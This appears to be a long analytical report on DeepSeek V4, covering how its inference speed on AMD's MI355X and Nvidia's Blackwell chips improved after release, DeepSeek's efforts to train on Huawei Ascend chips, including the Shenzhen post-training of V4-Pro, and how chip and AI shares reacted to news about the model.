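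Over the next four weeks, AMD's engineers and their collaborators added 31 performance patches to a special version of SGLang. SemiAnalysis announced the result as a 110-fold increase in throughput, from 20.4 tokens a second per GPU on 25 April to 2,256 on 21 May. The two measurements come from very different tests, the first with 8 simultaneous requests using FP8 and the second with 256 using FP4.

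The table shows throughput per GPU, with the speed per user in brackets:

| Requests at once | 25 April (FP8) | 2 May (FP4) | 21 May (FP4) | Rise since 25 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.4 (2.4) | 115.8 (13.9) | 348.2 (41.8) | 17 times |
| 32 | 42.0 (1.2) | 247.0 (7.3) | 811.7 (24.0) | 19 times |
| 64 | 67.4 (0.9) | 359.9 (5.2) | 959.6 (16.8) | 14 times |
| 256 | – | – | 2,256.1 (9.4) | – |

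With the same number of requests, throughput rose by a factor of 14 to 19. Comparing the best result from each day gives a factor of 33, but the best result on 25 April gave each user less than one token a second, which was too slow to sell.

The change of number format is less of a distortion. With FP4, AMD's engineers had the chip run the model as published, and customers did get the extra speed. But part of the improvement came from the new format rather than from kernel tuning.

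A fairer test is how much work the chip can do at a speed people would accept. At 10 tokens a second per user, AMD's engineers raised throughput from 169 on 2 May to 2,162 on 21 May, almost 13 times, using FP4 on both dates. A server that could give 16 users about 10 tokens a second each at the start of May could give 256 users nearly the same speed three weeks later.

AMD's chips were still far behind Nvidia's. At 15 to 30 tokens a second per user, a normal range for a commercial service, the B200 was four to five times as fast as the MI355X when both ran the same test with the same serving program and number format. The hardware does not explain the gap, since on paper the MI355X has 60% more memory than the B200, the same memory bandwidth and 12% more computing power. Only its links to other chips are slower, and SemiAnalysis considered that a minor handicap.

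The B200's release-day result makes the gap look even wider. It was 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt, or about 650 per GPU at the 2.17 kilowatts per GPU that Shan and colleagues assume. The MI355X reached 140 per GPU at the same speed per user on 21 May, after nearly four weeks of work. If the two tests used the same prompts, Nvidia's untuned release-day software was more than four times as fast per GPU as AMD's tuned software.

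Many AMD customers also had to wait longer for the improvements. On 22 May, the main version of SGLang still lacked most of the patches, and SemiAnalysis expected it to be about ten times slower than the special version.

### AMD catches up, from June to November

On 10 June, AMD (2026) said the MI355X matched or beat the B200 and B300 on throughput per GPU across most speeds. This claim was premature because the AMD results came from a submission that InferenceX had not yet accepted. The results also relied on ATOM, and Shan and colleagues wrote that month that ATOM had no production customers.

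Two days later, a second independent benchmark produced very different results. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replayed the work of real coding agents to measure how many agents a system could serve at once. At the lowest service level, three quarters of requests had to run at at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% had to get their first token within 10 seconds. According to Forkast, the GB300 NVL72 could serve 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 26 times the MI355X's 3,551.

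That comparison was unfair to AMD. Nvidia had supplied tuned settings for its GB300, while Artificial Analysis had built the MI355X settings itself and warned that they probably left more room for improvement. The comparison was also between a 72-GPU rack and an 8-GPU server. But a customer without AMD's help might have got a result close to the lower figure.

In August, SemiAnalysis published results from its agent benchmark, AgentX, which replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test used an updated V4-Pro from 13 August. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. AMD's MI355X with SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar, about four months after V4's release.

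On 21 August, improvements to vLLM by Nvidia and Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's developers, broke the tie and put the B200 ahead again, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The B200 with SGLang and the B300 with vLLM had been ahead all along. AMD's chip was most competitive when it served few users quickly. It fell behind under heavy load, where its software for spreading work across chips was weaker.

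By late November, AMD had caught up on this test. The table combines SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs MI355X* with its companion page, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs MI355X*:

| Nvidia chip | Tokens/s per user | Nvidia, tokens/s per chip | MI355X, tokens/s per chip | Nvidia, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
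| B200 | 80 | 47,026 | 61,233 | $0.010 | $0.007 |
| B200 | 136 | 20,031 | 21,543 | $0.024 | $0.019 |
| B200 | 192 | 6,236 | 7,352 | $0.077 | $0.057 |
| B300 | 68 | 69,326 | 73,525 | $0.009 | $0.006 |
| B300 | 128 | 21,984 | 22,685 | $0.029 | $0.018 |
| B300 | 189 | 9,139 | 7,903 | $0.069 | $0.053 |

These numbers are much higher than May's because most of the agents' input is cached, so they should not be compared with the 2,256.

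The MI355X had 8% to 30% higher throughput per chip than the B200. It was roughly level with the B300, which was ahead only at the highest speed. AMD's cost advantage is larger, mainly because its chip costs less to run. Multiplying each chip's throughput by its cost per token gives about $1.50 an hour for the MI355X, $1.70 for the B200 and $2.30 for the B300. The B300 was ahead per megawatt at all three speeds, by 4% to 27%.

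AMD's software was still improving quickly half a year after the release. In early October, SemiAnalysis had listed the MI355X at 36,512 tokens a second when each user received about 80 tokens a second, so its throughput rose by about two thirds in about six weeks. In the October figures, a GB300 NVL72 was 23% to 86% ahead per chip, though SemiAnalysis warns that its method can distort comparisons with racks that split prefill and decode.

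The November pages do not name AMD's serving program. If it was ATOM, few customers would have seen these speeds, because Quilici and colleagues could name only one production user of ATOM, a small advertising unit at Alibaba. AMD had also caught up with Nvidia's Blackwell chips when Nvidia was already replacing them. By then, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* listed results for Blackwell's successor, Rubin.

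### What early access would have been worth

Nvidia's chips ran V4 well on release day, but AMD's barely ran it at all. The maturity of the companies' software explains most of this difference. Early access can't explain it, because neither company reportedly had any.

AMD probably lost more than Nvidia by not having early access to V4. DeepSeek's own CUDA kernels and its work with the SGLang and vLLM teams gave V4 early tuning for Nvidia's chips, even if Nvidia's engineers never saw the model. AMD had much less of this indirect help.

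Nobody ran V4 on software that Nvidia or AMD had prepared in advance, so the value of early access can only be estimated. If AMD had received V4 four weeks early and made the same progress, it would have had its 21 May results at release. Those results were 14 to 19 times better than its actual results at release, but AMD would still have been four to five times slower than the B200. On the same assumption, Nvidia's customers could have had the fivefold saving on the GB300 from the start.

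These are upper limits, because much of the progress depended on the release, which let developers at many companies share code openly and check it against public benchmarks every few days. A small team working in secret would probably have been slower.

With even one week of early access, AMD could have launched with a slow but usable service. Between 25 April and 2 May, throughput on its chips rose more than fivefold at every load tested on both dates. Most of that gain came from basic work, such as supporting FP4 and replacing the slow fallback routines, which requires access to the model but little outside help.

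AMD's record with other models also suggests that early access helps but is not enough. On 28 April, four days after V4's release, AMD (2026), one of the first hardware partners for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, announced "optimized support from day one" for that model. AMD could evidently prepare for a large Chinese model when the developer cooperated, although V4's unusual attention mechanism probably needed more new kernels than Xiaomi's model did.

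In February, AMD had also worked with Alibaba to support Qwen 3.5 on the day of its release (AMD, 2026). Yet SemiAnalysis found that the model's throughput on the MI355X rose by up to 19 times over the next three months. AMD's like-for-like gain on V4 was about as large, so the advance work on Qwen had left most of the tuning undone.

Both companies' chips can also run a new model poorly in its first week. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X could handle short requests on the first day, but vLLM was "completely unusable" on it for realistic agent work during the first week, according to Quilici and colleagues. Nvidia's B200 also did badly, because the model was too big for one B200 server and vLLM could not yet combine speculative decoding with the method it used to split the model across several.

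Ben Bajarin's prediction to Reuters that tuning would now take weeks instead of months was partly right. AMD made V4 usable on its chips in about a week, whereas TrendForce wrote that chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. The prediction also held for Nvidia, which made most of its reported gains within about six weeks.

It was too optimistic about AMD catching up with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis made the same mistake in May, when it thought AMD could close the fivefold gap to the B200 within a couple of weeks. AMD took nearly four months to match even the B200's weaker software on cost. Such delays seem normal for AMD, which took 14 weeks to beat the B200 on cost with GLM-5, another Chinese model.

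There is also little evidence for Bajarin's explanation that AI coding tools had made the work faster. Shan and colleagues credit "thousands of engineering hours" and name several of the engineers but do not mention such tools. The engineers may well have used them, as most programmers did by 2026.

DeepSeek withdrew V4-Pro from its own service on 14 September, less than five months after releasing it and weeks after AMD first matched Nvidia's B200. Other companies could still run the published weights, but AMD's best results came when V4-Pro was no longer DeepSeek's leading model.

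## Training DeepSeek models on Huawei chips

The speedups to V4 on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips after its release were for inference, which is less demanding of a chip than training. By December 2026, there was no public evidence that DeepSeek had trained a large model from start to finish on Huawei chips.

### Why training is harder than inference

During inference, text passes forward through the model and the parameters stay the same. A training step also starts with a forward pass, but a backward pass then computes a gradient for each parameter, which shows how to change it to reduce the model's error. The optimiser then makes the changes. Kernels written for inference cover only the forward pass, so a chip that runs V4 inference well may lack good kernels for the backward pass and the optimiser.

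Training also takes far more memory. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter w: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. In simplified form, each step is

w ← w − η · m/√v

where η sets the size of the step. Because the changes are tiny, the optimiser applies them to a 32-bit copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't erase them. With 16-bit working weights and gradients, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need:

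| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Working weight | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| Gradient | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Average gradient (m) | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Average squared gradient (v) | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 25.6 TB |

That is about thirty times the size of the weights DeepSeek published, and it leaves out the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

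The chips also have to stay synchronized, because each group processes different text and the groups must combine their gradients before any can update the model. They all wait for the slowest. Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, compared 256 cards to an orchestra of 256 musicians who must play well both individually and together, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026).

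If a chip fails during inference, the service loses a few requests and sends the next ones elsewhere. In training, one failed chip usually stops the whole run, and engineers have to restart from the last saved copy. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips, the size DeepSeek used for V3, would have a failure about every 21 hours.

Numerical errors also do more damage in training than in inference, where a rounding error may spoil one answer. In training, the error changes the weights, and every later step builds on them. The model's error can suddenly jump (a "loss spike"), and sometimes the run never recovers. DeepSeek used several techniques to keep V4's training stable, including a cap on some of the values inside the experts, according to *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义* (王, 2026), a report from the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities.

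### The failure in 2025

DeepSeek's models were running on Huawei's Ascend chips by early 2025. Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University writes in a book about Ascend that Huawei and DeepSeek set up V3 and R1 on more than 3,000 of the chips in about three days over the Lunar New Year holiday. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, repeated his account in November 2026.

In August 2025, news reports said DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run on Ascend chips for R2, the planned successor to R1, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the reports blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

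36Kr's account of a mid-2025 training failure, translated by ChinaTalk, probably describes the same episode, because the timing and the change of chips match.

All three reported causes matter more in training than in inference. An inference service can work around an unstable server, and a few dozen chips can run the model without the rest of the cluster. The training failure is therefore consistent with Ascend's success in inference, and suggests that the main problem was getting many chips to work together reliably rather than the speed of each chip.

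### Huawei's statement about V4-Flash

On 24 April 2026, hours after V4's release, Huawei said its chips had been used in training the smaller model, Flash. The usual English wording is a Reuters paraphrase, relayed by The Daily Star, which says Huawei confirmed that its chips "were used for part of Flash's training". The sentence Reuters quoted directly from Huawei is about running V4 on Huawei's supernodes and does not mention training.

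The claim became broader in some retellings. The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reports that Huawei said its chips contributed to "some of the V4's training process", which readers could take to include V4-Pro. The Soochow Securities report says that Ascend chips were used in training V4-Flash, but that V4-Pro was still being adapted for training on Chinese chips.

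Neither Huawei nor DeepSeek is known to have said which part of the training ran on Huawei chips, and Quartz (2026) described the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown.

Huawei's Ascend chips were most likely used in post-training. Unemployment Labs later found signs of an Nvidia Blackwell chip in V4-Flash's initial weights, which suggests that pre-training at least began on Nvidia hardware. V4's post-training also included a lot of work that suits Ascend chips. DeepSeek trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them and the optimiser adjusts the weights. Writing the answers is inference, so Ascend chips could have done it without computing gradients, and Huawei could still have truthfully said that they took part in training.

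This would also explain an apparent contradiction in November, when 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend only for inference in the previous generation and had not yet used it for training. Cailian Press wrote more carefully that DeepSeek had "mainly" used Ascend for inference.

王's conclusion that V4 had proved Chinese chips could support training a top general-purpose model is far stronger than the evidence supports. The brokerage report's technical evidence is V4's four-bit number format, TileLang kernels and fused expert kernel, none of which shows which chips trained the model.

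### The post-training of V4-Pro in Shenzhen

On 5 June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had completed "full-parameter" post-training of V4-Pro on Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. This means the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. A common alternative needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The team used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

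The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute led the team, according to the announcement, although Tom's Hardware called the team "Huawei-led". 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) lists the institute's partners as the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and teams from Huawei. It does not list DeepSeek. Because this was outside work on a published model, it is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original.

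Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement included no benchmark results, no running time and no comparison with Nvidia's chips. It called the news the latest in "a series of dubious claims" from the Chinese state. The institute answered part of this criticism on 22 July with a technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which gives benchmark results and a detailed breakdown of how the time was spent.

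The paper also explains why some accounts mention 384 chips. The team used the CloudMatrix384, a supernode that joins 384 of Huawei's 910C chips, so the number does not give the size of the cluster. Three supernodes would have 1,152 chips, which would fit the government's "at least 1,000".

#### How the team made it efficient

The main measure in *SLAI T-Rex* is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' maximum speed used for arithmetic the model requires. The team got 11.67% with the existing open-source setup, so the chips took more than eight times as long as they would have at full speed. It got 34.22% after its changes.

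Before those changes, communication took up 52.2% of the total running time of the chips' kernels:

| Type of communication | Share of communication time | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up partial results and gradients | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Passing data between groups of layers | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Expert traffic, which DeepSeek had worked hard to hide in its own software, was a small problem here because the supernode has fast links. The largest overhead came from combining gradients and from splitting individual matrices across chips, which then had to add up their partial results. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so a simple setup needed to split each matrix four ways. The team managed to split the attention layers' matrices only two ways and keep each expert whole.

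The team also divided the model's layers into eight stages, like an assembly line. Chips lose time waiting for work from the previous stage, so the team shortened the waits by giving each chip several small groups of layers instead of one large group. It rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that overlaps expert traffic with computation, because it would have used too much memory to speed up a minor part of the work. Even with the chosen schedule, memory use peaked at 52 to 55 gigabytes.

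To save memory on the chips, the team kept the optimiser's data in the servers' ordinary memory. The chips would normally have to wait for this data at every update, so the team moved it in pieces. While a chip updated one piece, it fetched the next and sent back the previous one.

The backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 16.86% of computing time, more than any other operation. The chip's vector units spent less than a tenth of that operation on arithmetic, because most of the time went to moving scattered data and working out where to find it. The team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites a kernel, checks that it is still correct, measures its speed and tries again. AuraKernel made the operation about 1.2 times as fast. This saves only about 3% of computing time, so most of the overall improvement must have come from other changes.

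Many of those concerned small operations. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, and 58% of them finished in less than 20 microseconds. The team merged many of these into larger kernels so the chip didn't have to keep writing results to memory and reading them back.

#### What the model learned

The team trained V4 for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling staff or routing deliveries. The model has to turn a problem description into equations and code that a standard solver can run.

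The training had two stages. The first continued pre-training on specialised documents, many of them synthetic, to teach the model the subject. To make the synthetic ones, software generated and solved a problem, then a model solved it again from a description in words. The team kept the document only if the two answers matched. The second stage used about 10,000 worked examples.

V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team had developed the method on V4-Flash, whose score rose from 60.54% to 71.81%, above the 67.83% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. These gains show that the training worked, since a faulty backward pass would normally leave a model unchanged or make it worse.

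#### How far this is from pre-training

The team used far less data than the 33 trillion tokens in V4-Pro's pre-training. It had about 100,000 specialised documents for the first stage and 10,000 examples for the second. If each were 10,000 tokens long, and adding general text doubled the total, that would be 2.2 billion tokens, or 1/15,000 of the pre-training data.

The reported efficiency makes it possible to estimate how long the same cluster would have needed for pre-training. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For V4-Pro that is

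6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

By Huawei's figures, a 910C can do about 780 trillion operations a second, and 34.22% of that is 267 trillion. A thousand chips at that rate would need about 420 days. Finishing in 60 days would take about 7,000 chips, and one would fail roughly every six hours under the same five-year assumption. Efficiency tends to fall as clusters grow, so the actual number of chips would probably be higher.

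By the same rough count, V3's pre-training ran at about 343 trillion operations a second on each Nvidia H800. The Shenzhen team got more than three quarters of that speed from each 910C, much better than the failure of 2025 would suggest. But DeepSeek kept up its speed for nearly two months on 2,048 chips. The Shenzhen run shows that Ascend chips can update a model of V4-Pro's size correctly and at a reasonable speed, but it did not test whether they can do so for months on a much larger cluster.

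### The plan to train V5 on Ascend

On 3 November 2026, the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next major model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The newspaper cited several people in the supply chain, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits the same newspaper. People in the supply chain might know about chip orders but are less likely to know how DeepSeek will divide the work between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

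Two widely repeated details, the Ascend chip V5 would use and the 2027 date, have a weaker source. They are missing from the version of the report that Cailian Press published, but appear in the 金融界 item from the same day, which credits another outlet, 财闻, and carries a notice that AI generated the text from third-party data. The next day, Li (2026) gave both as part of DeepSeek's plan in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

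The details are still plausible. Liang Wenfeng expected Huawei's training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, which would make 2027 the first realistic year for a large training run. Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and decode, and in June it planned to offer the chip on its cloud service from August, months ahead of schedule, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

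Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the plan, and the company's public statements about Ascend did not address it. Cailian Press saw DeepSeek's September release of Ascend tools as groundwork for training as well as inference, which is reasonable because both need fast matrix multiplication and communication. But when DeepSeek published its serving software on 1 December, it said only that Ascend had been proven in inference (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026).

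Huawei could probably supply enough chips for a training run of V4-Pro's size. If each Ascend 950 reached 20% of its advertised FP8 speed, about 6,200 of them could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in 90 days. That is about six of the 1,024-chip supernodes that Huawei showed in Shanghai in July, and less than 1% of the 950PRs it planned to ship in 2026. Ten times as much computation would take about 62,000 chips in the same time. DeepSeek would have to take those chips from serving customers or buy more, and it was already short of capacity.

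Reliability is likely to be the harder problem. DeepSeek has now run the 950DT in live service, but a training run would need thousands of these chips to work in sync for months. DeepSeek's 2025 training attempt reportedly failed at this.

### What would count as a fully Chinese training run

Cailian Press wrote that V5 would show for the first time whether a top Chinese model could complete its pre-training on Chinese chips, but it gave no comparison with other Chinese labs' models to support the claim that this would be a first. It also noted that the Shenzhen run had involved no basic pre-training.

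A model trained wholly on Chinese chips would have to start from random weights and do all its pre-training and post-training on those chips. For a model built like V4, this would include training the specialist models. DeepSeek trained those separately and then used their output to teach the final model, so if they had been trained on Nvidia chips, the final model would still depend on Nvidia. A stricter definition would also include the trial runs researchers use to choose a design. These can take a lot of computing power, and outsiders would have almost no way to check which chips were used for them.

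To count as a frontier model, V5 would also have to come close to the best models available at its release. V4 was already several months behind the leading models in April 2026. If V5 only matched V4-Pro in 2027, it would show that Ascend chips can handle pre-training, but not that China can build a leading model without Nvidia.

The best evidence would be the kind of information that DeepSeek published for V3 but not for V4: the type and number of chips, the hours each stage took and how often the run stopped. If DeepSeek also published the weights, researchers could look for traces of the chip that created their initial values, as Unemployment Labs did with V4-Flash. A match with Nvidia hardware would cast serious doubt on a claim of wholly Chinese training, while a match with Ascend would support the claim but not prove it.

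## How investors reacted

Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei is publicly traded, so investors who wanted to bet on V4 had to do so through other companies. They could trade Nvidia and AMD in New York, Cambricon in Shanghai, and the Chinese contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong in Hong Kong. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors. Two of DeepSeek's rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu (traded as Knowledge Atlas), had also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

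Investors received important news about V4 in late February, at the start of March and on 24 April. Only the April release clearly moved share prices, mainly in Hong Kong.

### After the Reuters story

On Thursday 26 February, the first full trading day after Reuters reported that DeepSeek had withheld V4 from American chipmakers, Nvidia fell 5.46% and AMD about 3%. But Nvidia had published its quarterly results on Wednesday evening, at almost the same time as the Reuters report. Asianet Newsable's retelling of the report, *DeepSeek Reportedly Withholds Latest AI Model From Nvidia And Other US Chipmakers* (2026), was online by 5.30 pm New York time that day.

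Investors sold Nvidia shares even though revenue had risen 73% to a record $68.1 billion and profit had more than doubled to $43 billion, according to RTHK's *Nasdaq resumes sell-off as Nvidia dips despite results* (2026). Kathleen Brooks, research director at the broker XTB, thought some had hoped that Nvidia would raise its forecast of the year's sales above $500 billion, according to Chiou (2026) in *US close*. Singh (2026), in *Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results*, wrote that investors also sold because Nvidia was putting its money into other AI ventures with uncertain returns instead of paying more to shareholders. The shares had also closed at a three-month high the day before.

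A simple calculation helps to separate news about a company from the mood of the whole market:

unexplained change = share's change − β × index's change

Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the index moves 1%. The Nasdaq fell 1.18% that day. With β = 1, Nvidia's unexplained change is −5.46 − (−1.18) = −4.28 percentage points. With β = 1.5, it is −3.69 points.

That leaves about four points of Nvidia's fall to explain. Similar companies also fell, with Broadcom, TSMC, Intel and AMD each down about 3%. DeepSeek had reportedly withheld V4 from AMD as well as Nvidia, but AMD fell no more than Intel, which the Reuters story did not mention, so AMD's fall shows no sign of a V4 effect. Nvidia fell about 2.5 points more than these companies, and its own results are the obvious reason.

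The size of the fall is also evidence against V4 as the cause. The 4.28% drop cut Nvidia's market value by about $200 billion, far more than a few weeks' delay in tuning one Chinese model would explain, especially when Nvidia was selling almost no data-centre chips in China. According to Asianet Newsable, a US Commerce Department official had told Congress on the Tuesday that, as far as the official knew, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers.

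On 25 February, MiniMax fell 14.4% and Zhipu 10.7% in Hong Kong, although the Hang Seng, the city's main index, rose 0.66%, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Hang Seng Index closed up 0.66%* (2026). The Reuters story has the same date, but it apparently came out well after the Hong Kong market closed at 3 am New York time, so the falls were probably not a reaction to it.

On 26 February, when Hong Kong investors could trade on the story, the Hang Seng fell 1.4%. Husna (2026), in *Hang Seng Under Pressure at Finish*, attributed the fall to the response to Nvidia's results and tension between the United States and Iran. In Shanghai, the STAR 50, an index of large technology companies that includes Cambricon, rose 0.85%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese shares close mixed Thursday* (2026). These moves give little sign that investors saw early access as a major victory for Chinese chipmakers.

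### After the Financial Times report

The Financial Times published its report on V4's launch and Chinese chip partners on 27 February. The United States and Israel bombed Iran before markets reopened on Monday 2 March.

SMIC fell 4.7% that Monday, according to Trading Economics' *Hang Seng Tumbles to Finish at 6-Week Low* (2026). The Hang Seng was down 2.5% at one point, and poor February car sales in China added to investors' worries about the war. In New York, Nvidia rose 2.9% and the Nasdaq 0.36%. Trading Economics' *US Recover to Close Mostly Flat* (2026) explained that investors were moving into cash-rich technology companies, which they expected to withstand the conflict. RTHK's *Wall Street ends mixed on volatile trading* (2026) also described strong buying of AI shares after early losses.

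If the Financial Times report had been the main influence, SMIC should have risen and Nvidia might have fallen. Both moved the other way.

Cambricon's share price is harder to interpret because the company published its 2025 results on the evening of 27 February. It made a net profit of 2.059 billion yuan after a loss the year before, according to GMT8 Press' *Semiconductor giants report fast performance, releasing the potential of "core" energy* (2026). Any change in its share price on the Monday would have reflected those results as well as the V4 report and the war. Mainland electronics shares lost 5.07% that week, according to Li and Luo's brokerage note *头部企业业绩验证行业高景气度* (2026).

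MiniMax's shares fell 9.6% on Wednesday 4 March, when the Hang Seng fell 2.0%, according to Trading Economics' *Hang Seng Under Pressure at Finish*. Subtracting the index's fall leaves 7.6 points unexplained. Fear of V4 is a possible cause, since many people expected it to launch that week. But MiniMax had published its first annual results as a listed company two days earlier, and its shares had fallen by more on 25 February without any new report about V4. The shares are so volatile that even a fall of nearly 10% is weak evidence for any one cause.

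### On the release

DeepSeek released V4 on Friday 24 April while Asian markets were open. SMIC and Hua Hong jumped because investors expected V4 to run on Chinese chips, according to RTHK's *HK stocks edge higher, buoyed by DeepSeek* (2026). MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas fell, according to a post on the broker Futu (2026). In New York, Nvidia's shares reached a record high and its market value rose back above $5 trillion, according to Financial News' *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap* (2026) and TIKR's *Nvidia Stock Hits Record Highs As Market Cap Crosses $5 Trillion*.

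| Share | Change on 24 April | Main explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong | +15% | V4 would run on Chinese chips |
| SMIC | +10% | V4 would run on Chinese chips |
| MiniMax | −9.44% | More competition from DeepSeek |
| Knowledge Atlas (Zhipu) | −9.05% | More competition from DeepSeek |
| AMD | +14% | Intel's results |
| Nvidia | +4.32% | Intel's results |

Some articles give smaller changes because they were published before the market closed. Oninvest's *DeepSeek has released a new "competitor to ChatGPT and Claude"* cites Bloomberg figures of 9.4% for SMIC and just over 13% for Hua Hong. The Standard reported MiniMax down 7%.

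The Hang Seng rose only 0.24% that day, so the general market explains almost none of the share price changes in Hong Kong, nor why chip manufacturers rose while AI labs fell. V4's release explains both moves, and no other news that day is known to have affected both groups in this way. These moves are much better evidence of how investors reacted to V4 than anything from February or March.

Still, investors may not have thought carefully about who would benefit. Hua Hong rose more than SMIC, even though SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips. Some investors may also have misunderstood what Huawei's chips had done. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend processors, which it had not.

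Mainland investors were calmer. The CSI Semiconductor Industry index rose 1.8%, while the Shanghai Composite fell 0.33%. These investors were also worried about stalled talks between the United States and Iran, and about the White House's accusation the day before that China was stealing American labs' technology on an industrial scale.

In a wider rally soon afterwards, Moore Threads rose more than 11% in early trading and Hygon more than 6%. Traders named V4 as one of three causes, according to GMT8 Press' *A broad semiconductor rally erupts as a RMB 600 billion leader surges*. Another was that China was replacing foreign technology with its own more quickly, a shift that had begun long before V4.

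Cambricon's shares had their best day of the month on 30 April, rising by the 20% daily limit to a record 1,699.96 yuan. The company had just reported a 185% rise in first-quarter profit, to 1 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026). V4 had been out for less than a week, so it could not have contributed to profit for a quarter that ended on 31 March.

### Why Nvidia did not fall as it had in 2025

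Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On the day of V4's release, they closed at a record $208.27, which valued the company at $5.06 trillion.

The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed V4. Intel had published surprisingly good results the night before and rose 24%, its best day since 1987, according to CNBC's *Nvidia stock closes at record, pushing market cap past $5 trillion*. Investors were also buying chip shares ahead of the big cloud companies' results the following week. Nvidia gained much less than AMD or Intel, so V4 could have reduced its gain by a percentage point or two without anyone noticing. But a fall like 2025's would have been hard to miss, and there are several explanations for why it did not happen.

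One possible explanation is that investors already knew V4 was coming, so share prices already reflected the news. Reports about V4 had circulated since January, and its support for Huawei's chips had been public for weeks. This helps explain the calm in New York but fits less well with the reaction in Hong Kong, where the release still moved four shares by 9% or more. Perhaps investors there had doubted the earlier reports until Huawei confirmed its support for V4.

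V4 was also less impressive for its time than R1, since by DeepSeek's own estimate it was months behind the leading models. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told CNBC that V4 was unlikely to cause the same stir as R1 because investors were used to cheap, competitive Chinese models. Su also saw much stronger competition within China than when R1 was released.

A model that ran well on Huawei's chips was not an immediate threat to Nvidia because investors had little Chinese revenue left to remove from their forecasts for the company. Weijin's *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment* (2026), published two days after the release, similarly argued that Chinese and American AI infrastructure had become much less connected. But after R1, investors had feared weaker demand for chips everywhere, including in the United States.

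The shortage of computing power is a better reason to doubt that fear. Gordon reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage because they could not keep up with demand. Chinese labs had raised prices too. If customers are already waiting for capacity, a company can use a more efficient model to serve more of them with the same chips, and it has little reason to buy fewer. Nvidia's February forecast of $78 billion in revenue for the next quarter showed no sign of falling demand.

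The shortage is probably the most important difference from 2025, although investors' experience with R1 must have helped keep them calm. They had seen Nvidia's stock recover from its fall after R1 and reach new records, so panic selling over another DeepSeek model would have looked foolish.

### What analysts told clients

In February, Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies told Reuters that losing early access would have a minimal effect on Nvidia and AMD. After the release, Chinese brokers focused on the benefits for Chinese chipmakers. In a client note of 26 April, *DeepSeek V4 发布点评* (2026), Guosen Securities predicted that demand for Chinese computing power would soon surge. Four days later, 王 kept a positive rating on the computer sector and saw V4 as a breakthrough for training on Chinese chips.

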